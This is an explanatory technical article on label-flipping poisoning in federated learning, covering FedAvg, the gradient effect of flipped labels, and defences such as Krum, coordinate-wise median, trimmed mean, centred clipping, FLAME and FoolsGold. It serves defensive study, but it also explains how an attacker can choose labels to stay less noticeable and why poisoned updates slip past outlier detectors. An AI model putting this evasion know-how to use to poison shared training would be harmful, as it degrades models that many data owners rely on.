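# Label-flipping poisoning in federated learning: why outlier detection on updates can miss it, and what performance tests add

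## Federated training, flipped labels and two ways to check an update

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stays with its many owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a coordinator, which merges the results into the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term at Google, with a focus on phones, where data is often private and often too large to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses including next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank.

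In federated training, the coordinator never sees the training examples, so a participant with wrongly labeled examples can follow the protocol and still send back a harmful update. Label flipping means mislabeling the examples deliberately. The coordinator can look for updates that stand out from the rest. This often works when participants hold similar data, but it is much less effective when their data differ, because honest updates then stand out too.

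### One round of training

The participants are *clients* and the coordinator is the *server*. The standard procedure, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters $w_t$, the numbers that fix the model's behaviour. Client $k$ then makes a few passes over its $n_k$ local examples. In each pass it adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the labels. It ends with parameters of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns them. The server averages what comes back, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of examples:

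$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients in the round, and $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s *update*. A client with 300 of the round's 1,000 examples has a weight of 30%, though some experiments give every client the same weight. The server then sends out the new parameters and the next round begins.

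So the server gets an update and a count of the client's training examples. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients declare the size of their own datasets and the server has no effective way to check it. The labels are even harder to check, because nobody else has a copy. On a phone, they come from ordinary use. The next word a person types is the label for the words before it, and deleting or sharing a photo labels the photo.

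Updates leak some information about labels. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) had one client take a single training step on five private sketches. They recovered four of the five labels from the update alone with a simple rule, and all five with a rule that needed careful tuning. But these are the labels the client trained on, which may be wrong. To catch a flip, the server would also need the picture, and the reconstructed pictures were generic examples of each class, not the client's own drawings. If the client had relabelled a circle as a donut, the same procedure would presumably have returned the label "donut" and a drawing of one. The leak also shrinks when updates are averaged. The method got 75% of the label counts right when given only the combined update of five or ten clients, while an even guess across the classes would have scored 80%.

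### What counts as label flipping

In label flipping, a client changes the labels of some of its training examples but not the inputs or the training code. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the server is honest and that a malicious client can alter the data on its own device, but not other clients' data, the training procedure or the server's averaging. The attack requires no knowledge of the model, so a non-expert can carry it out. In the paper's version, the attacker picks a *source class* and a *target class* and relabels every source-class example it holds as the target class. For example, it might label photographs of airplanes as "bird", hoping the shared model will learn to classify airplanes as birds.

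Other versions relabel every class at once with a fixed permutation. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, swap class 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) moves each of ten labels up by one, with 9 becoming 0. The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, includes an inverse flip, which turns label $l$ into $L-l-1$, where $L$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8.

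A partial flip applies such a rule to a fraction of the examples. Rahman and colleagues draw a new random subset every round. *BRFID* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, tests flip rates from 0 to 60% at one client, whose model then learns to classify attack traffic as benign. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) adds a stronger variant, in which each flipped example counts several times in the client's training. A client could get much the same effect by copying the flipped files, without changing the code.

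The attacker can also use the shared model to choose labels, since every client in the round receives it. One rule relabels each example as the class to which the current model gives the lowest probability, which maximizes the loss on that example. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) instead describes rules that pick the class closest to the source class in the model's internal features, or the class whose label produces the smallest gradient, on the assumption that the model learns to confuse similar classes more easily. The first rule would suit an attacker who wants a large effect on the model, while the survey's rules would suit one who wants a less noticeable effect.

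Label flipping is easy to confuse with *model poisoning*, in which the client can send any update it likes. It can reverse the sign of its honest update and enlarge it, send random noise, or, if it knows the other clients' updates, compute one that falls just within their spread. A client that only flips labels has far less freedom, because its update comes from ordinary training on the wrong labels. Such an update isn't designed to get past an outlier detector, so when it does, the explanation has to lie in the detector and in the other clients' data.

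Label flipping also differs from a *backdoor* attack, in which the attacker adds a trigger to some training inputs and relabels them so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran both attacks on the same ten clients, who were training a sketch recogniser. The flip relabelled circles as donuts. The backdoor put a white 32-pixel pattern in the corner of a fifth of each malicious client's training images and relabelled those images as donuts. The results differed most when all ten clients were malicious. The flipped model classified 97.8% of ordinary circles as donuts, and its overall accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 97.6% without an attack. The backdoored model classified 54.7% of triggered images as donuts, but its accuracy on clean images was still 96.8%. A test on clean, correctly labelled circles would expose the flipped model but could easily miss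 the backdoored one, so evidence that a defence stops one attack is only weak evidence that it stops the other.

Most experiments on label flipping make a large share of the clients malicious, such as 20% of 50 clients in Shrestha and Joshi's experiments and up to 40% in *AntiFLipper*. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that such shares are unrealistic for large phone deployments. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million devices. Such shares are more plausible in a small federation of organisations. *BRFID* has three clients, so the one with a tampered labelling pipeline makes up a third of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in effect, that organisations sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, which is a good reason to expect untampered training code but a weaker reason to expect correct labels.

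### How alike the clients' data are

If each client receives a random sample of the same dataset, the clients' data are *independent and identically distributed* (IID). On average, each client's loss then equals the loss over the whole dataset, and honest updates are noisy estimates of the same update. Real clients' data are rarely IID, since a phone, for example, holds one person's data. The difference that matters most for label flipping is *label skew*, where some classes are common at one client and rare or absent at another.

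Researchers who start from a public dataset have to create the skew themselves, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five clients might receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of one class. Each of the other classes gets its own draw. The smaller the parameter α, the more skewed the draws tend to be. Values in the literature run from 0.01 to 10,000, and from about 100 upwards the data are close to IID.

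Rahman and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 20 clients. At α = 1 the clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 images each, and at α = 0.1 between 143 and 10,704. This kind of split makes the clients unequal in size as well as in labels, so a few clients can dominate a round when the server weights updates by client size.

The same α can produce different skews, depending on how the data are split. Perifanis and Pavlidis fix each client's size and then draw its mix of classes, instead of dividing each class among the clients. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a split with one fixed α mostly changes label proportions and leaves out other ways real clients differ, so training tends to look smoother than it would in practice. They prefer natural divisions in the data where they exist, such as one client per writer in a handwriting dataset.

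### Measuring harm and detection

*Global accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the shared model classifies correctly. *Source-class accuracy* is the same share among source-class examples only (many papers call it recall). The *attack success rate* is the share of the relevant test examples that receive the label the attacker wants. Take an invented test set of 1,000 animal pictures, and an attacker who relabels foxes as dogs:

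| True class | Pictures | Classified as cat | Classified as dog | Classified as fox | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 500 | 475 | 20 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| Dog (target) | 400 | 14 | 384 | 2 | 96% | 95% |
| Fox (source) | 100 | 5 | 65 | 30 | 30% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 88.9% | 94.5% |

The model's accuracy on foxes has fallen by two thirds, or 60 points, but global accuracy has dropped by only 5.6 points. Foxes are a tenth of the test set, so the loss lowers global accuracy by 6 points, and classifying a few more dogs correctly adds back 0.4. Real experiments show a similar pattern. When 40% of clients flipped dogs to cats on CIFAR-10, Tolpegin and colleagues saw source-class accuracy fall to 0% while global accuracy fell from 78.3% to 74.4%. With a hundred equally common classes, losing one completely could lower global accuracy by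 at most one point.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that attacks that degrade a model broadly usually show up in its ordinary performance figures. Permuting all the labels is one such attack. Flipping labels from one class to another can stay hidden until someone breaks the figures down by class.

The same attack success rate in two papers can describe very different damage, because the rate is calculated differently for different attacks. For a flip from one class to another, it is the share of source-class examples that the model assigns to the target class, which is 65% in the table. For a permutation, Rahman and colleagues measure how often the prediction matches the permuted label across all test examples. Models also make some of these mistakes without any attack. The unpoisoned sketch recogniser of Perifanis and Pavlidis mistook 3 of 500 circles for donuts.

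The other measures concern the clients. The *detection rate* is the share of malicious clients that a defence excludes, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest clients that it wrongly excludes. If 8 of 20 clients are malicious and a defence excludes all 8 along with 3 of the 12 honest ones, its detection rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 25%. Under label skew, losing those 3 honest clients can harm the model, since one of them may have held most of the examples of some class. Only the harm measures apply to defences that dampen extreme updates without excluding any clients.

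### Position or performance

*Shielding Federated Learning* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into three groups by what the server relies on. *Distance-based* defences compare the updates with one another and discard or down-weight those that lie far from the rest. Krum, for example, keeps the update closest to its neighbours. *Statistics-based* defences replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median of each parameter. *Performance-based* defences test updates on labelled examples. Zeno, for example, scores an update largely by how much it lowers the loss on a small validation set. Shi and colleagues use the same three groups and add a fourth for methods that change the training objective, but they could place only one method in it.

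Distance-based and statistics-based defences both judge an update by where it lies relative to the others in *gradient space*, where every update is a point. A performance test instead checks whether the model predicts correct labels. The distinction is not always clear. Both surveys class FLTrust as performance-based because it needs clean labelled data at the server, but it measures the angle between a client's update and one that the server computes from that data.

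Shi and colleagues consider performance tests much more reliable than distance-based defences, but they think distance-based defences suit label flipping because it easily causes significant changes in the parameters. Results from Rahman and colleagues support this view when clients have similar data, but count against it when their data differ. They had 40% of 20 clients flip all their labels on CIFAR-10 and tested LFighter, which detects label flipping by clustering updates to the model's output layer. With IID data, it caught every attacker and excluded no honest clients. With the same attack and number of attackers at α = 1, which is only moderate skew, it caught 46% of the attackers and excluded 8% of the honest clients.

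When does a harmful update look normal among honest ones, and do performance tests catch the harmful updates that outlier detection misses? Someone has to supply labelled examples for these tests, and if the examples include no foxes, the results won't show that the model has stopped recognising them.

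## What a flipped label does to an update

A client that only flips labels runs the same training code as the other clients, so the false labels affect its update only through the loss. For the loss that most classifiers use, an exact formula gives the false labels' effect on the model's last layer.

### The gradient of one example

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its *feature vector* $h$. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a table of weights $W$, with one row per class, to get a score $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

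$$z_c=W_c\cdot h,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most networks also add a constant to each score, which behaves like the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. The label is a *one-hot* vector $y$, with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other class. *Cross-entropy* loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class:

$$L=-\log p_{\text{label}}=-z_{\text{label}}+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

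The *gradient* of the loss is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter rises. When the score $z_c$ rises, the second term of the loss rises at the rate $p_c$, and the first term falls at the rate 1 if $c$ is the labelled class. So the slope for each score is $p_c-y_c$, and the slope for each row of weights is the same number times the features:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=p_c-y_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_c}=(p_c-y_c)\,h$$

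In training, the client moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Suppose the classes are fox, dog and cat, and the model gives a picture of a fox the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). With the correct label, the *residual* $p-y$ is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), so the step slightly raises the fox score and lowers the other two. With the label "dog", the residual is (0.9, −0.95, 0.05), so the step makes much larger changes, lowering the fox score and raising the dog score. The cat row of the output layer gets the same small step with either label.

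Now write $e_s$ and $e_t$ for the one-hot vectors of the source class and the target class. Flipping the label changes the last-layer gradient by

$$(p-e_t)\,h^\top-(p-e_s)\,h^\top=(e_s-e_t)\,h^\top,\qquad \text{with norm } \sqrt2\,\lVert h\rVert$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The probabilities cancel, so the shift is the same for an untrained model and a nearly perfect one if both compute the same features.

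The earlier layers have no such constant. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write the gradient of the whole network as the residual multiplied by a matrix of slopes that show how each parameter affects each score. The matrix depends on the input and the current parameters but not on the label, so a false label still acts only through the residual. However, how far it moves the early layers depends on the network.

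### A limit on the damage per example

The squared length of the residual is $\lVert p\rVert^2+1-2p_{\text{label}}$, which is never more than 2, so no label, true or false, can produce a last-layer gradient longer than $\sqrt2\lVert h\rVert$. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a slightly looser limit of $2\lVert h\rVert$ for models that consist of only a last layer. They use it to bound how far a poisoned client's gradient can lie from the honest average.

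Model poisoning has no such limit, since the client can multiply every number in its update by a million. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\max(x,y)$, whose slope in either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who reports the slope directly can report 50, a value that no choice of inputs could produce.

The limit applies to each example, so a client with more data can still influence the average more. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for poisoned datasets of up to 100 times the average size.

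### Early and late in training

The size of the shift is fixed, but the gradient it alters changes a great deal during training. Here is the residual for a picture of a fox, first with its correct label and then with the label "dog", for three states of the model:

| Probabilities (fox, dog, cat) | Length, labelled "fox" | Length, labelled "dog" | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 120° |
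| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 1.31 | 147° |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.93 | 0.51 | 159° |

A model that has learned nothing gives every class the same probability, so the correct and flipped labels produce gradients of equal length. They point in very different directions, but a server that measured only length could not tell them apart. Once the model is confident and right, the flipped label's gradient is more than ten times as long as the correct label's. In the last row, the model classifies the fox as a dog, and the false label makes the gradient shorter. In general, flipping the label raises the squared length by $2(p_s-p_t)$, so a flip stands out by length only to the extent that the model already gives the true class a higher probability than the false one.

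This also explains the trade-off between the attackers' labelling rules in the previous section. Relabelling an example as its least likely class gives the longest last-layer gradient of any label, while relabelling it as the most likely wrong class gives the shortest of any wrong label.

Real networks go through the same stages. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. The model first learned to predict the true labels, even for many of the mislabelled pictures, and only later memorized the false ones. Liu and colleagues and *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) explain this order in the same way. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first because there are more of them, but their residuals shrink towards zero as the model learns them, and the mislabelled examples then dominate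 the gradient.

The last layer is also a fair guide to the whole network's gradient, at least for one example at a time. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (*Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, 2021) found that after a few passes over the data, the length of the residual approximates the length of the full gradient. This approximation requires the gradients of the class scores to be similar in size and roughly at right angles to one another.

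People who clean datasets use this contrast to find wrong labels. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) compares the length of each example's residual with the median for examples with the same label. A federated server can't do this without the individual examples. A long gradient also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Paul and colleagues trained on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the longest residuals and lost no accuracy, so many of those examples were evidently hard but useful. They also found that leaving out a small group with the very longest residuals improved the model, and that the improvement was larger when some labels were wrong.

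These calculations test a remark in *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) that label flipping does "not change the magnitude of the gradients". *Zeno* uses this to explain why plain averaging still worked on CIFAR-10 with 8 faulty workers out of 20, since gradients of equal size could cancel out. All workers drew from the same data, and each sent the gradient for a batch of 100 images. The faulty workers replaced every label $l$ with $9-l$.

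For the last layer, the remark is exactly right while the model gives every class the same probability, because flipping a label then only swaps rows of the gradient and leaves its length unchanged. The remark becomes less accurate as the model learns, but it may not have been far off in that experiment. A model that fits the workers' mixed labels would give about 60% to the true class and 40% to the flipped one. The honest residuals would then have length 0.57 and the flipped ones 0.85, a ratio of only 1.5. The model would still rank the true class first, which could explain why averaging did well even if the lengths were unequal. With one faulty worker in 20, the same calculation gives lengths of 0.07 and 1.34, a ratio of 19. Flipped gradients are therefore conspicuously long when a few clients flip all their labels, but harder to spot by length when many clients do, because the mixed labels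 keep the model unsure.

Gradients from label-flipping and honest clients can be very close in length. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that, on IID data with images scaled to length one, the gradients of label-flipping clients were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% longer than those of honest clients. The scaling and a small step size probably kept the lengths close by keeping the model's predictions low in confidence.

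### Dilution by correctly labelled examples

The server receives an average over all of a client's examples. A client with ten equally common classes flips 10% of its labels when it relabels one whole class. If the flipped examples have similar feature vectors, the client's average last-layer gradient shifts by $0.1\times\sqrt2\lVert h\rVert$, or about $0.14\lVert h\rVert$. If those vectors point in different directions, their contributions partly cancel and the shift is smaller.

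The significance of $0.14\lVert h\rVert$ depends on the rest of the client's gradient. With the confident model in the table, each correctly labelled example has a residual of 0.12, so the clean 90% contribute at most $0.11\lVert h\rVert$ to the average, while the flipped 10% contribute about $0.13\lVert h\rVert$. Late in training, a tenth of the examples can therefore supply more than half of the gradient, and the clean examples do less to hide the attack.

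Whether a flip stands out also depends on how much honest clients differ from one another. Early in training, when feature vectors are still much alike, the average last-layer gradient is roughly $(p-q)h^\top$, where $q$ lists the client's share of each label. Suppose fox, dog and cat are equally common overall and the model gives each a probability of one third. If a client draws 500 examples at random, chance differences in $q$ typically move its gradient by about $0.04\lVert h\rVert$, so the $0.14\lVert h\rVert$ shift from flipping a tenth of its data would stand out. With 50 examples, chance differences typically move the gradient by $0.12\lVert h\rVert$, nearly as much as the flip does. An honest client with 50% foxes, 20% dogs and 30% cats lies $0.22\lVert h\rVert$ from the average, further than a client with even shares that flips a tenth of its data.

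In that early state, a client that relabels some foxes as dogs sends the same last-layer gradient as an honest client that has fewer foxes and more dogs. The gradients differ later, once the features distinguish the two animals. The honest client's extra dogs then have small residuals, while the attacker's relabeled foxes have large ones because their features don't match their labels.

Poisoned updates may not differ much from honest ones, though. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022), each of 100 clients held handwritten digits of a single class, and four of the ten clients with sevens relabeled them as ones. In the weights of the two affected classes, the four malicious updates formed a group very close to the updates from honest clients that held ones.

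Perifanis and Pavlidis trained only the last layer of their sketch recogniser, so their results show how clean examples dilute flipped labels, without any effect from earlier layers. They used FLTrust. When three of the ten clients flipped labels, the average cosine between a client's update and the server's trusted one was 0.41 for honest clients (roughly 66°) and 0.23 for malicious ones (roughly 77°). Even with all ten clients malicious, every update pointed partly in the trusted direction, because at least 64% of each client's data had correct labels. The honest clients' updates were far from the trusted one because their data was skewed and the researchers had deliberately given them drawings that were difficult for the model.

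### Dilution by other parameters and local training

The last layer usually holds a tiny share of a network's parameters. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network of about 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10 twice, first with correct labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs. They compared the two updates:

| Part of the update | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle |
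|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Weights of the cat and dog classes | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |

In the weights of the two affected classes, the flipped update was almost three times as long as the unflipped one and pointed in a largely opposite direction. Across all weights, the distance between the two updates was about 2,500, or 0.7% of their length.

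A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that honest clients vary independently by about 0.001 in every parameter, and that a flip moves the last layer by 0.5 and leaves the other layers unchanged. Across the 5,130 parameters of this network's last layer, two honest clients are about 0.10 apart, while an honest and a malicious client are about 0.51 apart. Across a whole network of 22,000 parameters, the distances are 0.21 and 0.54. With 11 million parameters, they are 4.69 and 4.72, because the small differences between honest clients add up across millions of parameters to far more than the effect of the flip.

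The results of Jebreel and colleagues follow this pattern. With IID data, they could tell honest updates from malicious ones by eye when they plotted the whole updates of a 22,000-parameter network. For the larger network, they had to plot the last layer alone to see the difference, so they built LFighter to cluster only part of that layer.

The number of parameters can't fully explain the table, however. If the other parameters had moved about as much as those in the output layer, the whole update would have had a length of roughly 3,400, not 351,000. Some other part of the update was much larger, possibly the running averages that this type of network stores to rescale its internal signals. A server that compares whole updates without rescaling the parts may be comparing mostly quantities like these, which depend little on the labels.

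The flip also affects the earlier layers, but it is harder to recognise there. Jebreel and colleagues point out that the error signal for an early layer mixes the errors of all the later ones, and that early layers mostly extract features that all classes share. *FL-Defender* (2022) adds that even the last layer contains many weights for classes that the attack doesn't involve, and for those classes attackers and honest clients have the same objective.

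In FedAvg, a client also takes many steps before it sends its update. With 500 examples in batches of 50, five passes make 50 steps, so the last layer can move up to 50 times as far as it could in one step. An attacker rarely gets near this limit because the residuals on its flipped foxes, though large at first, shrink as its local model learns to classify foxes as dogs. If the attacker has flipped all its foxes, it has no correctly labelled ones to counteract this learning.

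Honest clients' models drift further too, each towards its own data. A client with no foxes has a positive residual $p_{\text{fox}}$ on every example, so every step lowers its fox score, as it does for an attacker that has flipped all its fox labels. The attacker's push is stronger on fox-like features but in the same direction. *Poison to Detect* (2025) analyses this drift for clients that make four to seven local passes and flip some of their own labels as part of a detection method. It attributes most of the accuracy loss to the false labels when clients have similar data, and to the drift when their data differ strongly.

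### Bounded, small and typical

An update trained on flipped labels can be limited, modest or hard to distinguish, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. Papers on label flipping often describe them as though they were a single property.

An update is *bounded* if its length can't exceed some limit. The loss function alone guarantees this for the last layer, and the limit is the same for honest and malicious clients that have the same feature lengths and take the same steps. A bounded update can still be large. With its label flipped, the fox example has a residual of length 1.31, which is close to the limit of 1.41 and ten times as long as its residual with the correct label.

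The size of the shift depends on the share of examples the client flips, how much the model has learned and which parameters the server compares. Even a small shift can stand out when honest gradients vary little. If every client drew 5,000 examples at random in the three-class example, honest gradients would typically lie only $0.01\lVert h\rVert$ from the average, so a shift of $0.14\lVert h\rVert$ would be unmistakable.

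An update is *typical* if honest clients send similar ones, so whether it is typical depends on their data as much as on the attacker's. In the experiment with one digit per client, the attackers flipped the label of every example they held, so they had no clean data to dilute the effect. Their updates still resembled those of honest clients, because some honest clients had only examples of the digit 1.

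## How outlier detectors judge an update

A server that looks for outliers can inspect only the updates, so it needs a rule for deciding when one differs too much from the rest. Some rules measure distances between whole updates, while others rank the values of one parameter at a time, limit the length of each update, or compare directions. Unlike these rules, FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar to one another.

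### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can fully control a weighted average of updates. If it knows the other updates, it can send the vector that brings the average to the value it wants. They call such a client *Byzantine*, meaning that it may send anything, and assume that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine.

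An obvious repair is to use the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two malicious clients can defeat this by working together. One sends a very distant vector, which drags the centre of all the updates towards it, and the other sends that centre and wins. *Krum* avoids the problem by leaving distant updates out of the sum. The server gives each update the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

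where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. It then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. The proof requires $2f+2<n$, which allows up to 8 malicious clients out of 20. In that case the score covers the ten nearest updates. A malicious update has at most seven malicious companions, so at least three of its ten neighbours are honest, and it can't get a low score without lying near them.

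Krum discards most of the clients' updates, so people usually prefer *Multi-Krum*, which averages several low-scoring updates. Blanchard and colleagues choose these by running Krum repeatedly and removing the selected update each time. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version, in which the server scores every update once and averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. It also gives the first proof that this simpler version is robust, nine years after Krum appeared.

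In an invented round, seven clients train a model with two parameters, and $f=2$. Clients X and Y are malicious, and each update's score covers the three updates nearest to it.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the three nearest | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 2, 2, 4 | 8 |
| B | (9, 1) | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| C | (11, 1) | 2, 2, 4 | 8 |
| D | (10, 2) | 2, 2, 4 | 8 |
| E | (8, 0) | 2, 4, 8 | 14 |
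| X | (2, 8) | 1, 98, 100 | 199 |
| Y | (2, 9) | 1, 113, 113 | 227 |

Krum selects B's update, (9, 1). Multi-Krum with $m=5$ averages A to E and gets (9.6, 0.8), which is the average of the honest updates. A plain average of all seven gives (7.4, 3.0). X and Y lie very close to each other, but that lowers only one of the three distances in each of their scores.

### One parameter at a time

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the clients' values separately for each parameter. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for each parameter and averages the rest. In the definition by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, parameter $k$ of the result is

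$$g_k=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x\in U_k}x$$

where $U_k$ contains the values that survive the trimming. In the example, the median is (9, 1). Trimming two values from each end gives (9, 1.33).

The server applies these rules to each parameter separately and doesn't label any client as malicious. It may drop a client's value for one parameter and use its value for the next, so there is no detection rate to report. The median needs no estimate of how many clients are malicious, but the trimmed mean does, because its guarantee holds only if $\beta$ is at least the malicious share.

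Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean against label flipping. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at random among the clients and had the malicious ones replace each label $y$ with $9-y$. With 2 malicious clients out of 40, the attack lowered a simple linear classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8% under plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. With 1 malicious client out of 10 and a small neural network, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% under plain averaging, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean. They point out that the malicious clients sent "moderate values", not extreme ones. So these rules can work against flipped labels, at least when the clients' data are IID and few clients are malicious.

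The trimmed mean helped much less in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* by Shrestha and Joshi, where 10 of 50 clients flipped all their labels on skewed MNIST data. At α = 0.5, final accuracy averaged 77.5% with trimming and 72.8% without it, and the standard deviation across five runs was about 30 points in both cases. Skew may not be the only reason, because each round used ten clients and the server trimmed just one value from each end. A random draw of ten clients includes at least two malicious ones 65% of the time, and if their values lay at the same end, trimming left at least one in the average.

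### Length and direction

*Centred clipping* limits how far any client can pull the result away from a reference point $v$, usually the previous round's aggregate. The server moves the reference by

$$v\;\leftarrow\; v+\frac1n\sum_i(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

and may repeat the step a few times. An update within distance $\tau$ of the reference counts in full, and the server shortens the pull of any other to $\tau$. If the reference is (9, 1) and $\tau=3$, one step in the example gives (8.84, 1.48). The honest updates all count in full. X and Y, at distances of 9.9 and 10.6, still pull the result towards themselves, but with less than a third of their original force.

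*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) combines this clipping rule with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. In its experiments, accuracy depended little on $\tau$, even across values from 0.1 to 1,000. Clipping is well suited to stopping a client that multiplies its update by a million. But Rahman and colleagues object that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size, which leaves nothing to clip.

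FLAME filters client models by direction and limits the length of their updates. *FLAME* (2021) presents the method as a defence against backdoors, but researchers also test it on label flipping. The server computes the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair of client models, clusters the models by these distances and keeps only the majority cluster. It then measures how far each client's model has moved from the last shared model and takes the median of these lengths, $S_t$. It shortens any remaining update longer than $S_t$ to that length, averages the results and adds random noise in proportion to $S_t$. FLAME can therefore exclude a client because its model points away from the majority, but never because of its update's length alone.

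*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced *FoolsGold* for an attacker who runs many clients, called *sybils*, with the same goal. Sybils can outnumber honest clients, so a rule that trusts the majority could end up trusting the attacker. FoolsGold instead adds up each client's past updates into a history $H_i$, because two sybils' updates can differ in a single round even when their histories agree closely. It gives each client a weight that starts from

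$$\alpha_i=1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

FoolsGold gives a weight near zero to a client whose update history closely matches another's. It also spreads the weights over the range from 0 to 1 and "pardons" honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil, but less closely than the sybils resemble one another. A lone attacker's history may not match any other client's, so the paper recommends combining FoolsGold with a defence that can handle a limited number of attackers.

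In the example, the cosine between the updates of X and Y is 0.9997, which FoolsGold would rightly flag as suspicious. But FoolsGold relies on honest clients sending updates that point in different directions, and the updates of A and E point in exactly the same direction, so their cosine is 1.

### The argument from outliers

Apart from FoolsGold, these rules rest on one argument:

1. *Clustering:* honest updates lie close together.
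2. *Separation:* harmful updates lie outside that cluster.
3. *Conclusion:* a server that removes or dampens outliers therefore removes the harm.

*Cronus* (2019) describes Krum as assuming that updates follow a normal distribution and that benign updates lie close to each other. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum requires honest gradients to be IID, which they are when the clients' data are IID, but it doesn't require a normal distribution.

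The proof also requires the honest gradients to be close together. Their typical distance from the true gradient, multiplied by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$, must be smaller than the length of the true gradient. For 20 clients, the factor is about 7 if two are malicious and 28 if eight are. Larger batches reduce the spread, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a good solution, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore promise only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small. Krum may well work when the condition doesn't hold, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

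Outlier detectors assume that honest updates cluster together and that malicious updates fall outside the cluster. A client that flips labels can't affect the first assumption, which depends on the honest clients' data. But its own update can fall inside the cluster even if the client doesn't try to hide it, because the update comes from ordinary training. This can happen when correct examples dilute the flipped ones, or when some honest clients' data really does have the labels that the attacker made up. Removing outliers also assumes that the server can do without them. That is safe when all clients hold similar data, but not when an outlier comes from the only client with examples of foxes.

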